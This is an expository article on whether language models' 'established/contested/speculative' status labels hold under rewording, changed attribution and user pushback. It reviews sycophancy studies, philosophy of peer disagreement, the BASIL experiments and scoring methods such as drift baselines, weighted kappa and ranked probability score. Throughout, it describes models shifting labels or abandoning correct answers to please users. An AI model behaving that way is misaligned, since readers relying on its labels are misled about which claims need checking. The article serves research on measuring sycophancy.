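# Do a language model's "established" and "speculative" labels hold under rewording, a change of author and pushback?

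## What a status label says and what could make it change

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft literature reviews, summarise papers and comment on manuscripts. In some of this writing, each claim has a status label, which records how well the overall evidence supports it. The label may be a word (established, contested or speculative) or a grade on a scale from very high to low confidence. "Established" means that the evidence is strong and specialists broadly agree. "Contested" means that there is a fair amount of evidence, but it conflicts or specialists disagree about what it shows. "Speculative" means that there is little evidence either way.

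Nobody who reads a forty-page review can check three hundred claims. Labels let a reader build on the established claims and focus on checking the rest. Marking a solid claim "speculative" wastes an hour of checking, but marking a shaky claim "established" does more harm because nobody checks it. And if rewording a claim would change its label, the reader has unknowingly been deciding what to check partly by how claims are worded.

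### Status, stated confidence and hedging

A claim's status is its standing in its field, while stated confidence is the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. A model might answer that the interpretation of quantum mechanics is contested, give that answer 99% confidence, and be right about both the status and the confidence. Conversely, a small model may give gallium's melting point, just below 30 degrees Celsius, with only 60% confidence, even though chemists established the figure long ago.

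Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, had 19 open models grade climate claims on a four-level scale and recorded the probability that each model gave to each level. The most probable level is the model's label, and the spread of the probabilities indicates how sure the model is of it. They numbered the levels 0 to 3 and measured the spread by the variance, which is zero if one level gets all the probability and 1.25 if the four share it equally. For Qwen2.5-32B the variance stayed between 0.067 and 0.093, roughly what results from putting 90% on one level and the rest on its neighbour. So when Qwen2.5-32B answers "medium", it is close to certain that the claim deserves a middling grade. Phi-4 was much less sure of its labels, with a variance between 0.574 and 0.592. Gemma-3-4B's probabilities were about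 as concentrated as Qwen2.5-32B's even in a condition where it graded none of the claims correctly, so a model can be sure of a label that is wrong.

Hedging is also different from labelling a claim's status. A writer can add or delete words such as "may", "appears" and "I think" without any change in the evidence. "Smoking may cause lung cancer", for example, hedges an established claim. Hedges were also a poor guide to accuracy in one early experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2023), which *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) describes. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer factual questions after an opening such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". It got 47% right after the hedged openings and 40% after the confident ones. If a model responds to a request for more caution by putting "may" in every sentence, readers can't use the hedges to decide which claims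 to check.

### The climate confidence scale

Climate scientists have used status labels for years, under written rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how IPCC author teams should grade a finding. A team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding in a nine-cell grid, where confidence rises towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. The team then chooses one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

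The grid leaves some room for judgement, so two teams could give different levels to findings in the same cell, as long as confidence generally rises with evidence and agreement. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports the evidence and agreement but assigns no confidence level. In every case it must also give readers a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind the grade, whereas a bare label from a language model comes without one.

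The IPCC keeps this confidence scale separate from its terms for probability, in which "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%. It needs both because a claim can be well supported even when it is about an uncertain event. For example, the claim that a fair coin lands heads half the time is very well supported, but the result of any one toss is very uncertain.

IPCC authors may also state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, if the evidence for it is overwhelming. A missing label in an IPCC report can therefore mark one of its firmest claims. In a model's review, a missing label might mean the same thing, or it might mean that the model failed to label the sentence.

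The US National Climate Assessment, a government report on climate change in the United States, uses a close relative of this scale with four levels. Its main findings almost always carry standardised terms for confidence and likelihood, according to Grade, Scheetz and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Language*. In condensed form, these are the definitions that Koneru and colleagues gave their models:

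| Level | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Strong: established theory, many sources, accepted methods | High consensus |
| High | Moderate: several sources, some consistency, varying methods | Medium consensus |
| Medium | Suggestive: few sources, limited consistency, new methods | Competing schools of thought |
| Low | Inconclusive: thin or inconsistent findings, untested methods | Disagreement |

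"Very high" confidence corresponds well enough to "established". "Contested" and "speculative" fit less neatly, because a single confidence level combines evidence and agreement, which the IPCC's grid keeps separate. A claim with plenty of evidence but low agreement is contested, and a claim with hardly any evidence is speculative, but both end up towards the bottom of a confidence scale. Readers should treat them differently, reading both sides of a contested claim and not relying on a speculative one at all. Experiments with climate labels are therefore good evidence on whether a model's label changes, but weaker evidence on whether a model can tell "contested" from "speculative".

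Human labels are also unstable in some ways. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a group tends to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates stay anchored to earlier versions more than they should. They suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. Editorial policy also affects which labels appear in print. The IPCC reserves its two lowest confidence levels for areas of major concern, whereas *Documenting Uncertainty*, part of a 2016 US government assessment of climate and health, reports confidence even where it is low.

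### How well models predicted the experts' labels in 2023

Whether a label is stable is a separate question from whether it is correct. Lacombe and colleagues ran an early test of correctness, which is now mainly of historical interest. They searched the three main volumes of the IPCC's sixth assessment and found 8,094 sentences ending in a confidence level in brackets. "Very low" hardly ever occurred, which left four levels. They set aside 300 test statements and, in June 2023, asked three commercial models to supply the missing level: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and Cohere's Command-XL.

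GPT-4 did best, matching the experts on 44.3% of the statements with no examples and 47.0% after seeing four worked examples. Three people without expertise averaged 36.3%. The models' answers also varied little with the experts' labels, which is more telling than their accuracy. If the levels are scored from 0 to 3, a perfect grader's average answer rises by one level for each step up in the experts' label. GPT-4's rose by about a third of a level, even with examples. All three models rated low and medium statements too high, so a reader who used the ratings to decide what to check could skip statements that need checking. The models could also decline to answer for lack of knowledge, but did so on at most 4% of prompts. The instructions described the model as a knowledgeable climate assistant, which may have discouraged declining.

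The models may have succeeded partly by repeating IPCC labels from their training data, which they could do without weighing any evidence. They separated the levels about twice as well in the volume published before GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended as in the two published later. The volumes cover different subjects, so Lacombe and colleagues could not rule out other explanations.

Raw accuracy can also be misleading because a model can score respectably, and even keep its labels perfectly stable, without discriminating between claims at all. Koneru and colleagues took 770 claims from the two latest National Climate Assessments, of which 415 carry the label "high" and only 13 the label "low". Answering "high" every time would score 54%. Given the bare claim and no pressure from a user, Mistral-7B scored 52.9% and Qwen2.5-7B 50.5%. These are small models, so their scores are weak evidence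 about the best current systems.

### A claim to test: do larger models give way more?

The example throughout is the claim that "larger language models give way to users more than smaller ones do". Size means the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Giving way, which researchers call sycophancy, means moving towards a user's view further than the user's reasons justify.

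The claim had good support at first. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They put a short biography of a user with certain opinions before a question and counted how often the model chose the answer that this user would like. Larger models did so more often. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, using questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. They saw no clear reason for the increase, but mention the possibility that larger models are simply better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. In that case, part of the trend would be due to reading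 comprehension.

Later results conflict on whether larger models are more sycophantic. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, found that sycophancy rose with size among Qwen models and did not fall with size among Llama-2 models. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found a large difference in the opposite direction when a user objected four times in a row to a model's position on a debate question without offering a counterargument. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model held its position for 4.90 turns on average and the 7-billion-parameter one for 0.83.

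Studies from 2026 have not settled whether larger or more capable models hold their answers better under pressure. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models and found that larger ones abandoned correct answers less often when the user suggested a wrong one, but were no better at correcting their own mistakes. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, at 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models of 7 to 14 billion. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), by contrast, reports that GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems and the much weaker GPT-3.5 on none. The paper's explanation is that GPT-3.5 could not construct a plausible path to the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 followed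 the hint on 24–32% of easier problems, so its zero on the hard ones is little evidence that it resists wrong hints.

The debate questions of Hong and colleagues were also matters of opinion, and larger models were firmer on them, so the disagreement can't simply reflect larger models yielding more on opinions and less on facts. The kind of pressure may matter more. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ranked ten leading models by how far they moved when a user stated the opposite opinion, and again by how far they moved when a user merely disputed the answer. The average correlation between the two sets of rankings was −0.01. If "giving way" isn't a single quantity, studies of which models do it more will keep producing conflicting results.

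"Contested" is a defensible label for the claim as worded because it has been measured many times and the results conflict. Narrower versions, such as one restricted to PaLM models and opinion questions, could justify a firmer label. A model could also easily pick up the wrong impression from the literature, since the literature summary in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (November 2026) still lists greater sycophancy in larger models among earlier findings and mentions no contrary result on size.

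### Three tests

Suppose a model writing a review labels a claim "contested". A researcher can then change something other than the evidence and ask for the label again.

The paraphrase test changes the claim's wording but keeps its meaning. The claim might become "susceptibility to user pressure increases with model size" or "smaller language models give way to users less than larger ones do". "Scaling up causes sycophancy" would not qualify, because it adds a causal claim.

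The attribution test changes only who is credited with the sentence. One version begins "Researchers at Google DeepMind report that", which is accurate, since Wei and colleagues worked there. Another begins "A post on an unknown blog argues that". The published experiments are the same in both cases.

In the pushback test, the model gives its label and a user then objects, "No, this is settled. Everyone in the field knows that larger models give way more." The user cites no study, because new evidence such as a large experiment might justify moving to "established". Koneru and colleagues pressed models on their climate labels in a similar way, and many of the models moved towards the level the user named.

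A researcher can use the paraphrase, attribution and pushback tests to ask whether a status label stays the same when the evidence has not changed. If it doesn't, the researcher can also ask whether the label still helps readers decide what to check.

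## When a changed label is a mistake and when it is not

A label that changes while the evidence stays the same looks defective, and there is a short argument that it must be:

1. A claim's status depends only on the evidence at large, including how far specialists agree about it.
2. Rewording the claim, crediting it to someone else or objecting to its label without new evidence leaves the evidence at large as it was.
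3. The claim's status is therefore the same before and after, so its label should be the same too.

If a model labels a claim "contested" the first time and "established" the second, at least one of the labels is wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

Step 2 is true as worded, because a user saying "no" doesn't change the result of any experiment. But a model never has all the evidence. It estimates a claim's status from its training and any documents in the conversation, and it can reasonably change that estimate when it learns something about the evidence, such as who collected it or who finds it unconvincing. A radiologist who hears that a colleague read the same scan differently has a reason to look again, even without new facts about the patient's lungs. The argument therefore works only where the model learns nothing about the evidence from the change.

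Step 3 rests on the assumption that only one label fits the evidence. This is a case of what philosophers call the uniqueness thesis, that for any body of evidence and any claim, exactly one level of confidence is rational. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the thesis but finds it more plausible for all-or-nothing judgements than for finely graded ones. Three labels make a coarse scale, so the assumption should fail mainly for claims near the border between two labels.

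Even when either label is defensible, a label that depends on phrasing is a problem. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and the same records. One is 65% confident in the simpler of two theories, and the other is 65% confident in its rival, which fits the data slightly better. The simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that the first doctor can't admit that the colleague's opinion is just as well supported and still order the treatment. Similarly, "contested" and "speculative" may both be defensible for a thinly studied claim, but if the phrasing determines which one the model uses, a reader who relies on the label has no good reason to skip the claim rather than check it, or the reverse.

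### Rewording

For rewording, the argument holds as long as the meaning stays the same, because the same studies bear on both versions. But it can be hard to make sure that the meaning is the same. "Larger models change their answers more often when users object" differs from the claim that larger models give way more, because it also counts changes that a user's reasons justify. Different studies therefore bear on it, and it could deserve a different label. "Larger models usually give way more" is weaker than the original claim and could deserve a firmer label. A model that labels either sentence differently from the original may be responding to the difference in meaning rather than making a mistake.

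Wording can also hint at who wrote a sentence, as when a claim reads like a press release, but this is weak evidence about the source. If a researcher rewords a claim without changing its meaning, any systematic change in the model's label is a mistake.

### A source's record and the data behind it

A source's track record is evidence when the reader can't see the data. If one laboratory's findings usually hold up and another's usually don't, a reader who has only a one-sentence summary should trust a finding from the first laboratory more. Once the reader can see the data, the laboratory's name loses most of its value as evidence.

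This is called "screening off", a term that *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson, 2009) takes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Suppose B makes A more probable, so that P(A | B) > P(A). C screens off B from A if B makes no further difference to the probability of A once C is known: P(A | B and C) = P(A | C). In Weatherson's example, a detective finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they are evidence that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows the suspect was there during the crime, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt.

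A source can work in the same way. Suppose findings from large experiments hold up 90% of the time and findings from small ones 40%, whoever runs them. Four out of five experiments by a well-known laboratory are large, compared with one out of five by anonymous bloggers. A reader who knows only the source should give the laboratory's finding an 80% chance of holding up and a blogger's finding 50%. If the reader then learns that the experiment was large, both chances rise to 90%, because the source was useful only as a clue to the experiment's size.

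The data in a paper rarely make its source completely irrelevant. The paper may leave out failed analyses, and an experienced team is more likely to know of results that count against its own. Someone who has read the whole paper can therefore still give some weight to who wrote it, but much less than before.

A byline should affect status labels even less, because a status describes the whole literature and not just one contribution to it. If a model already has information about the conflicting results on size and sycophancy, adding "Researchers at Google DeepMind report that" gives it almost no new evidence about the claim's status. An unknown blogger repeating the claim is no reason to lower the label either. The source can matter more when the claim is new to the model, but a report from a single team, even a good one, would seldom make the claim established. Experiments that vary the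 source are therefore easiest to interpret when the model is given the data.

### Disagreement as evidence

Pushback is harder to judge, because an informed person's objection can be evidence that the label is wrong. Philosophers have debated how much weight such an objection deserves in cases of peer disagreement, where two people who are equally good at judging a question draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

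*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the equal weight view, that each person in a disagreement should think the other equally likely to be right. Suppose two friends judge horse races equally well, and after a race each is confident that a different horse won. If each could reasonably be 70% sure of being right, then after many such disagreements each could conclude that the other was the worse judge, without ever learning which horse won. Elga considers this absurd. It would be absurd even if one friend had judged better, because comparing verdicts gives neither any evidence of that.

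Christensen reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks they should now be about equally confident in the two answers. They have to judge who is more likely to have made the mistake without relying on the disputed reasoning, so neither may argue "it's $43, so you made the mistake".

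That requirement still allows some objections to be dismissed. If the friend gives a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner can safely ignore it. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't checked. Confidence alone would not justify dismissing an objection, since the friend who gets $45 may be just as confident.

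Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they compare notes and settle on 80%, the equal weight view counts that as reasonable, although they have only averaged two mistakes. Kelly proposes weighing the original evidence together with the fact that someone disagrees. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less certain if a respected colleague rejects it, but the proof remains very strong evidence. On Kelly's view, how far someone should move depends partly on who read the evidence correctly. Nobody has a standing 70% preference for their own opinion, so Elga's argument from repeated disagreements doesn't apply.

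Weatherson traces the dispute to the principle that a person's judgement screens off the evidence behind it, so that someone who has judged a claim true can't count the evidence again in deciding who made the mistake. Weatherson argues that Elga's version of equal weight depends on this principle, and thinks the principle is false. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends the independence requirement and replies that less conciliatory views face some of the same difficulties.

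This dispute matters less for status labels than one might expect. All three philosophers accept that a peer's disagreement should usually have some effect and that an absurd answer may have almost none. Few users are a model's peers on a research literature, since some specialists know it far better and many users know it far less well. Elga's full statement of the view also covers disagreements between people who aren't peers. After a disagreement, a person should give themselves the same probability of being right that they would have given before thinking the question through, supposing that a disagreement of this kind arose. A developer could estimate this probability for a model from records of how often its label was right when it had given the label with a certain confidence and a user disputed it.

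"Established" partly means that specialists agree on a claim, so a specialist who disputes the claim reduces that agreement. In a field of several thousand people, one dissenter reduces it very little.

### What one objection is worth

Suppose a model gives a 75% probability, or odds of 3 to 1, that a claim is established. Suppose also that users object to the label "established" on 30% of the claims that deserve it and on 60% of those that don't. An objection is then half as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong, so by Bayes' rule it halves the odds, to 3 to 2, and the probability falls to 60%. The label is still more likely than not to be right, so the model should keep it but be less sure of it.

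The absence of an objection is also evidence. Users stay silent on 70% of the claims that deserve the label and 40% of the others, so silence should raise the model's probability from 75% to 84%. If the model lowers its probability after objections but never raises it after silence, the probability will fall on average for no good reason.

If the same user repeats the objection, nothing further should change. Someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the claim is established, so the repetition is little evidence either way. A model that mistakenly halves the odds each time will go from 75% to 60%, then 43%, then 27%, and will drop the label at the second objection. A second user who objects independently does justify the fall to 43%. As Kelly puts it, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen,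 who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Many of them had presumably taken their view from their teachers, so counting the philosophers on each side would exaggerate the evidence for both views. Counting the objections of fifty users who have read the same popular article would exaggerate the evidence in a similar way.

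The 30% and 60% are invented, and their ratio determines how much an objection should change the model's confidence in its label. If users object to right and wrong labels equally often, an objection is not evidence either way. If a well-supported claim is unpopular, users may object more often when the label is right, and an objection should then make the model slightly more confident. In a pushback test, the researcher usually objects whatever the model answers, so the objection carries no information. But the model may have no way to detect this, and a fair judgement of its response has to be based on the information available to it.

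The starting probability matters just as much. With these rates, a single objection justifies dropping any "established" label whose probability started below two-thirds. If the probability started at 95%, one objection should lower it only to about 90%, and it would take five independent objections to bring it below half. So some label changes under pushback are warranted, but they should occur mostly among the labels with the lowest starting probabilities.

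### BASIL: separating the user's pull from the evidence

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) noted in *BASIL* that a user's opinion may itself be evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily sycophantic. To separate sycophancy from a response to evidence, they asked models for the probability of an outcome in three conditions. In the first, the prompt gave a piece of evidence and no opinion. In the second, a named third party believed in the outcome because of that evidence, and in the third the user did ("I believe..."). The third party's opinion serves as a control, so if "I believe" moves a model further than "Emma believes", the extra movement comes from the opinion being the user's.

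The models worked on three tasks without certain answers:

- **Forecasting conversations.** The model saw part of a negotiation or argument and predicted how it would end, for example in a deal or a personal attack.
- **Judging morality.** The model judged whether an action was moral, such as skipping a friend's wedding because it was too far away. The evidence might be that the person had three children to support and could take no more days off.
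- **Judging cultural acceptability.** The model judged whether a behaviour was socially acceptable, and the evidence was the country where it took place.

A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the first two tasks. Two annotators checked a sample and, on average, rated 77% of the conversation evidence and 92% of the moral evidence as high-quality.

Since many of these questions have no correct answer, Atwell and colleagues compared each model with its own probabilities. They asked for the probability of the outcome before any evidence, P(X), and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs, P(E | X), and if it doesn't, P(E | not X). Bayes' rule then gives the answer to which the model has committed itself:

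P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

A model that answers 40%, 60% and 30% to these questions should put the probability of the outcome at 57% after seeing the evidence. An answer of 70% means it has over-updated, and 50% means it has under-updated. This test measures only consistency, so a model with absurd starting probabilities can still do well.

The table gives the average shifts towards the stated opinion, in log odds, when Atwell and colleagues asked each model once for a percentage. With natural logarithms, a shift of 0.69 doubles the odds.

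| Model | Third party's opinion, compared with none | User's opinion, compared with third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user's opinion shifted all six models' answers more than a third party's did. This extra effect was statistically significant, including when the researchers sampled five answers per question, but its size varied widely. A shift as large as Llama 3.2 1B's would move a model from 50% to 76%, while one as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's would move it to less than 52%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift also appeared when the opinion was a third party's. Comparing only "no opinion" with "user's opinion" would have put its sycophancy at 0.40, about five times the part specific to the user.

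The wording of the prompts also makes the comparison between user and third party cleaner than a comparison with the no-opinion condition. The prompt without an opinion instructed the model to suppose that the evidence was known to be true. When the user or a third party held an opinion, the evidence usually appeared only as that person's reason for it, so the model had grounds to doubt the evidence. Some of the difference between user and third party may still be justified, if a model can reasonably assume that users know more about the situations they describe than a stranger called Emma does.

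Atwell and colleagues also measured whether models moved further from their own Bayesian answers when the user gave an opinion. Overall the effect was small and went in both directions. When a model had already over-updated and the user's opinion pushed it further, its error grew, by 0.097 for GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had under-updated, the same push usually reduced its error, by 0.104 for GPT-4o-mini. In the example above, a model that says 50% when its own probabilities imply 57% becomes more consistent if it moves to 56% to flatter the user.

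These directions follow largely from arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high increases its error. The gains also depend on the design, in which users always believed the outcome that the evidence was meant to favour. A user who argued against the evidence would have pushed an under-updating model further from its Bayesian answer. Atwell and colleagues therefore treat the gains as accidents that hide poor reasoning. The Bayesian answer is also based on the evidence alone, with no weight given to anyone's opinion, so the justified fall from 75% to 60% in the earlier example would count as an error of 15 points. For this reason, the comparison with a third party is the better guide to sycophancy.

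The first of three remedies the researchers tried corrects the model's probabilities afterwards, without changing the model. Where the true outcomes were known, they adjusted the starting probabilities to match them, then multiplied the odds of the later ones by the same factor. This reduced the inconsistency, whereas correcting only the starting probabilities increased it.

The other two remedies train the model, and the researchers tested them on Llama 3.2 1B. For BayesSFT, they selected the 200 answers per task that came closest to the Bayesian result when nobody had given an opinion, then trained the model to give those answers in all three conditions. For BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of candidate answers and rewarded the one nearer the Bayesian result. Both methods significantly reduced the model's inconsistency. The user's extra pull fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and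 to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

After BayesSFT, however, a third party's opinion moved the model by 0.66, though it had almost no effect before. With five samples per question, the total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The training made the model treat users and third parties more alike, partly by making it more responsive to third parties. Both methods also reward giving the same answer regardless of anyone's opinion, and training a model not to yield can make it ignore good objections.

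BASIL's models are small or dated by late-2026 standards, and none of its tasks involves a status label, but its three-way comparison would be easy to apply to such labels. A researcher could ask for the label with no opinion stated, with a third party's objection, and with the user's objection, then count as deference to the user only the change beyond what the third party's objection produces.

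### How far a label may move

When only the wording changes, the label should vary no more than it does when a researcher asks the identical question twice.

A new source or a bare objection can justify a limited change in the label. For a source, the limit depends on how well its record predicts whether a claim is sound, and it shrinks towards zero as the model has more of the data. For an objection, the limit depends on how much more often such users object to wrong labels than to right ones. Repeating an objection should add nothing to its weight, and that weight should be the same whether the user wants a firmer or a weaker label.

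A model may change its label as far as new evidence warrants. If a large, careful experiment has settled a question and the model still labels it "contested", the model is making a mistake.

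## How to measure whether labels hold

To measure how pushback affects a model's labels, a researcher needs a baseline and a score that records the direction and size of each change. Suppose a model changes 22 of its 100 labels when a user objects to them. It might have changed 8 if the user had just asked again, and the total doesn't show whether the labels moved toward "established" or "speculative", or how far.

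### Designing the test

The researcher starts with claims that experts have already labelled, because a model's changed label may be closer to the experts' label than its original one was. Climate assessments and medicine both supply such claims. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, converted the evidence grades of 20,611 clinical claims to one four-level scale. But almost all the "very low" claims in that collection come from a single database of trial reports, and most of the "high" ones describe once-standard practices that later trials overturned, so a model could guess many of the grades from the style of the sentence. A smaller set of claims, written in one style and with similar numbers at each level, is safer.

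The researcher also has to check that each rewording means the same as the original. Two people who haven't seen the model's labels can judge whether either sentence could be true while the other is false, and the researcher can drop the pair if either person thinks so. An AI system can make this check more cheaply but may miss a change of meaning.

Researchers can reword the instructions as well as the claims. For *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), an AI model rewrote the instructions for labelling job tasks by their exposure to automation. Across three rewrites, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept its original yes-or-no label for 84.3–88.7% of 1,000 tasks. Some of the label changes in the remaining 11–16% may be due to drift rather than the wording.

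To measure drift, the researcher asks each question several times in the same wording, with a fresh session each time. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 128 studies of industrial chemicals on eight possible sources of bias, five times from the same passages. Only 62% of the ratings were identical in all five runs, though 90% stayed on the same side of the scale. Other tasks show less drift. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) repeated the same user challenges five times with three small models, and the categories of the replies were 88.6–96.7% stable on average.

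*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 answers per question. If a model gives way on 20% of tries, its most probable reply is still to hold firm, so a test that uses only the most probable reply will find no flips. Averaging many answers makes the result steadier but not more accurate, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found with AI essay graders. A version upgrade also shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, so the whole test should use one version of the model.

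Each test should change only one thing. SycEval, a benchmark that scripts user objections, reported that models yielded much more to objections made before their answer than to those made after it. Gupta and colleagues noticed that some of the early objections also named the answer the user preferred, while the matching late ones only said the model was wrong. In their own tests on small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. A researcher testing status labels should therefore report objections that name a label, such as "this is settled", separately from those that don't, such as "are you sure?"

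The user should also push both for firmer labels and for weaker ones. Seo and colleagues did something similar with factual questions, suggesting the right answer in one condition and a wrong one in another. Some models may become more cautious whenever anyone objects. Such a model would look sycophantic if the user only argued for weaker labels, and steadfast if the user only argued for firmer ones.

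Asking "is this claim established?" is risky for a related reason. Huang and Zhang found that pressure made many models answer "no" more often, whichever verdict "no" stood for. They prefer a free-form reply that ends with the verdict on its own line.

Finally, the test needs items whose evidence changes, or a model that never revises anything will get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", which is abandoning a right answer when the user offers nothing new, from "rational updating", which is correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. To test status labels, the researcher might first have experts agree on how a large new experiment should change a contested claim's label, then present the claim and the experiment to the model.

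Finding no statistically significant change is not enough to conclude that labels hold, because a small test often misses real effects. With 100 claims and a flip rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Gupta and colleagues therefore set a bound in advance and test whether the effect lies inside it.

No published study seems to have run the paraphrase, attribution and pushback tests on the same status labels. Tayebi Arasteh studied a similar subject by asking 22 open models to state the grades of clinical claims, but was investigating whether the models' internal activity held information that their stated grades lacked. The existing studies of each test use different models and claims, so a larger effect in one than in another may have nothing to do with the kind of change tested.

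### Scoring the changes

Huang and Zhang subtract drift from the flip rate claim by claim. Let rᵢ be the share of replies in which the model drops its first label for claim i after an objection. Let cᵢ be the same share when the researcher deletes the objection and leaves the rest of the conversation as it was. For N claims:

flip rate minus drift = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − cᵢ)

When the flip rate is 22% and drift is 8%, the objection accounts for 14 percentage points. The drift baseline keeps the model's first answer in the conversation because models tend to repeat their earlier answers. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, models changed an earlier answer far less often than if they had answered afresh. Fresh sessions would therefore overstate drift in a pushback test, but they are the right baseline for the paraphrase and attribution tests, where there is no earlier answer.

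Suppose a model labels a claim "contested" in 80% of fresh sessions and "speculative" in 20%. Two sessions with this wording will disagree 32% of the time. If a rewording makes the split 50–50, two sessions with the new wording will disagree 50% of the time, so the average drift between sessions with the same wording is 41%. The flip rate, which is how often an old-wording session and a new-wording session disagree, is 50%, only 9 points higher. In general, if the probabilities of label k under the two wordings are pₖ and qₖ, the flip rate minus the average drift is ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)². This is zero only if the rewording leaves every label's probability unchanged. Squaring makes moderate effects look small, so the researcher should also report the plain shift, here 30 points from "contested" to "speculative".

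A flip rate treats a move from "high" to "medium" like a move from "high" to "low". Weighted kappa counts distant moves more heavily and corrects for agreement by chance. Number the levels from 1 to K, and let Oᵢⱼ be the share of claims with label i before and label j after. Eᵢⱼ is the share one would expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated, which is the share with i before multiplied by the share with j after. Then:

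κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

A kappa of 1 means that all the labels match, and 0 means that they match no better than chance. Some researchers use linear weights, |i − j| / (K − 1). *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* reports kappa with both linear and squared weights for AI ratings of bias in medical trials. The squared version was mostly higher, which suggests that most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

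Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost all the claims have the same label. In the study by Adam and colleagues, two human reviewers agreed exactly on 81% of ratings, but their weighted kappa was only 0.138, because the great majority of the studies they rated had a low risk of bias and chance agreement was high. Gwet's AC2, which is less distorted by lopsided labels, was 0.964 for the same ratings.

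If the researcher can read the model's probability for each level, the ranked probability score, which Koneru and colleagues used for climate labels, shows changes too small to cause a flip. Let Fₖ be the total probability on levels up to and including k, and let Rₖ be 1 if the reference label is at or below level k and 0 otherwise:

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − Rₖ)², for k from 1 to K − 1

Lower scores are better. Suppose the experts' label is "high" and the model puts 90% on "high" and 10% on "medium". Its score is 0.01. If pushback changes the split to 60% and 40%, the model's label is still "high", but its score rises to 0.16. If the 40% were on "low" instead of "medium", the score would be 0.32.

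Weighted kappa and the ranked probability score require labels that can be ordered on a single scale, and "established", "contested" and "speculative" may not fit on one. A researcher could instead use unweighted kappa, which counts all disagreements equally, or ask the model to rate the evidence for a claim and the scientific agreement about it separately, as IPCC authors do.

### A worked example

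In this invented example, a model grades 100 claims and a user objects to each grade without naming another.

| Before the objection | High after | Medium after | Low after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Medium | 10 | 28 | 2 | 40 |
| Low | 4 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 34 | 16 | 100 |

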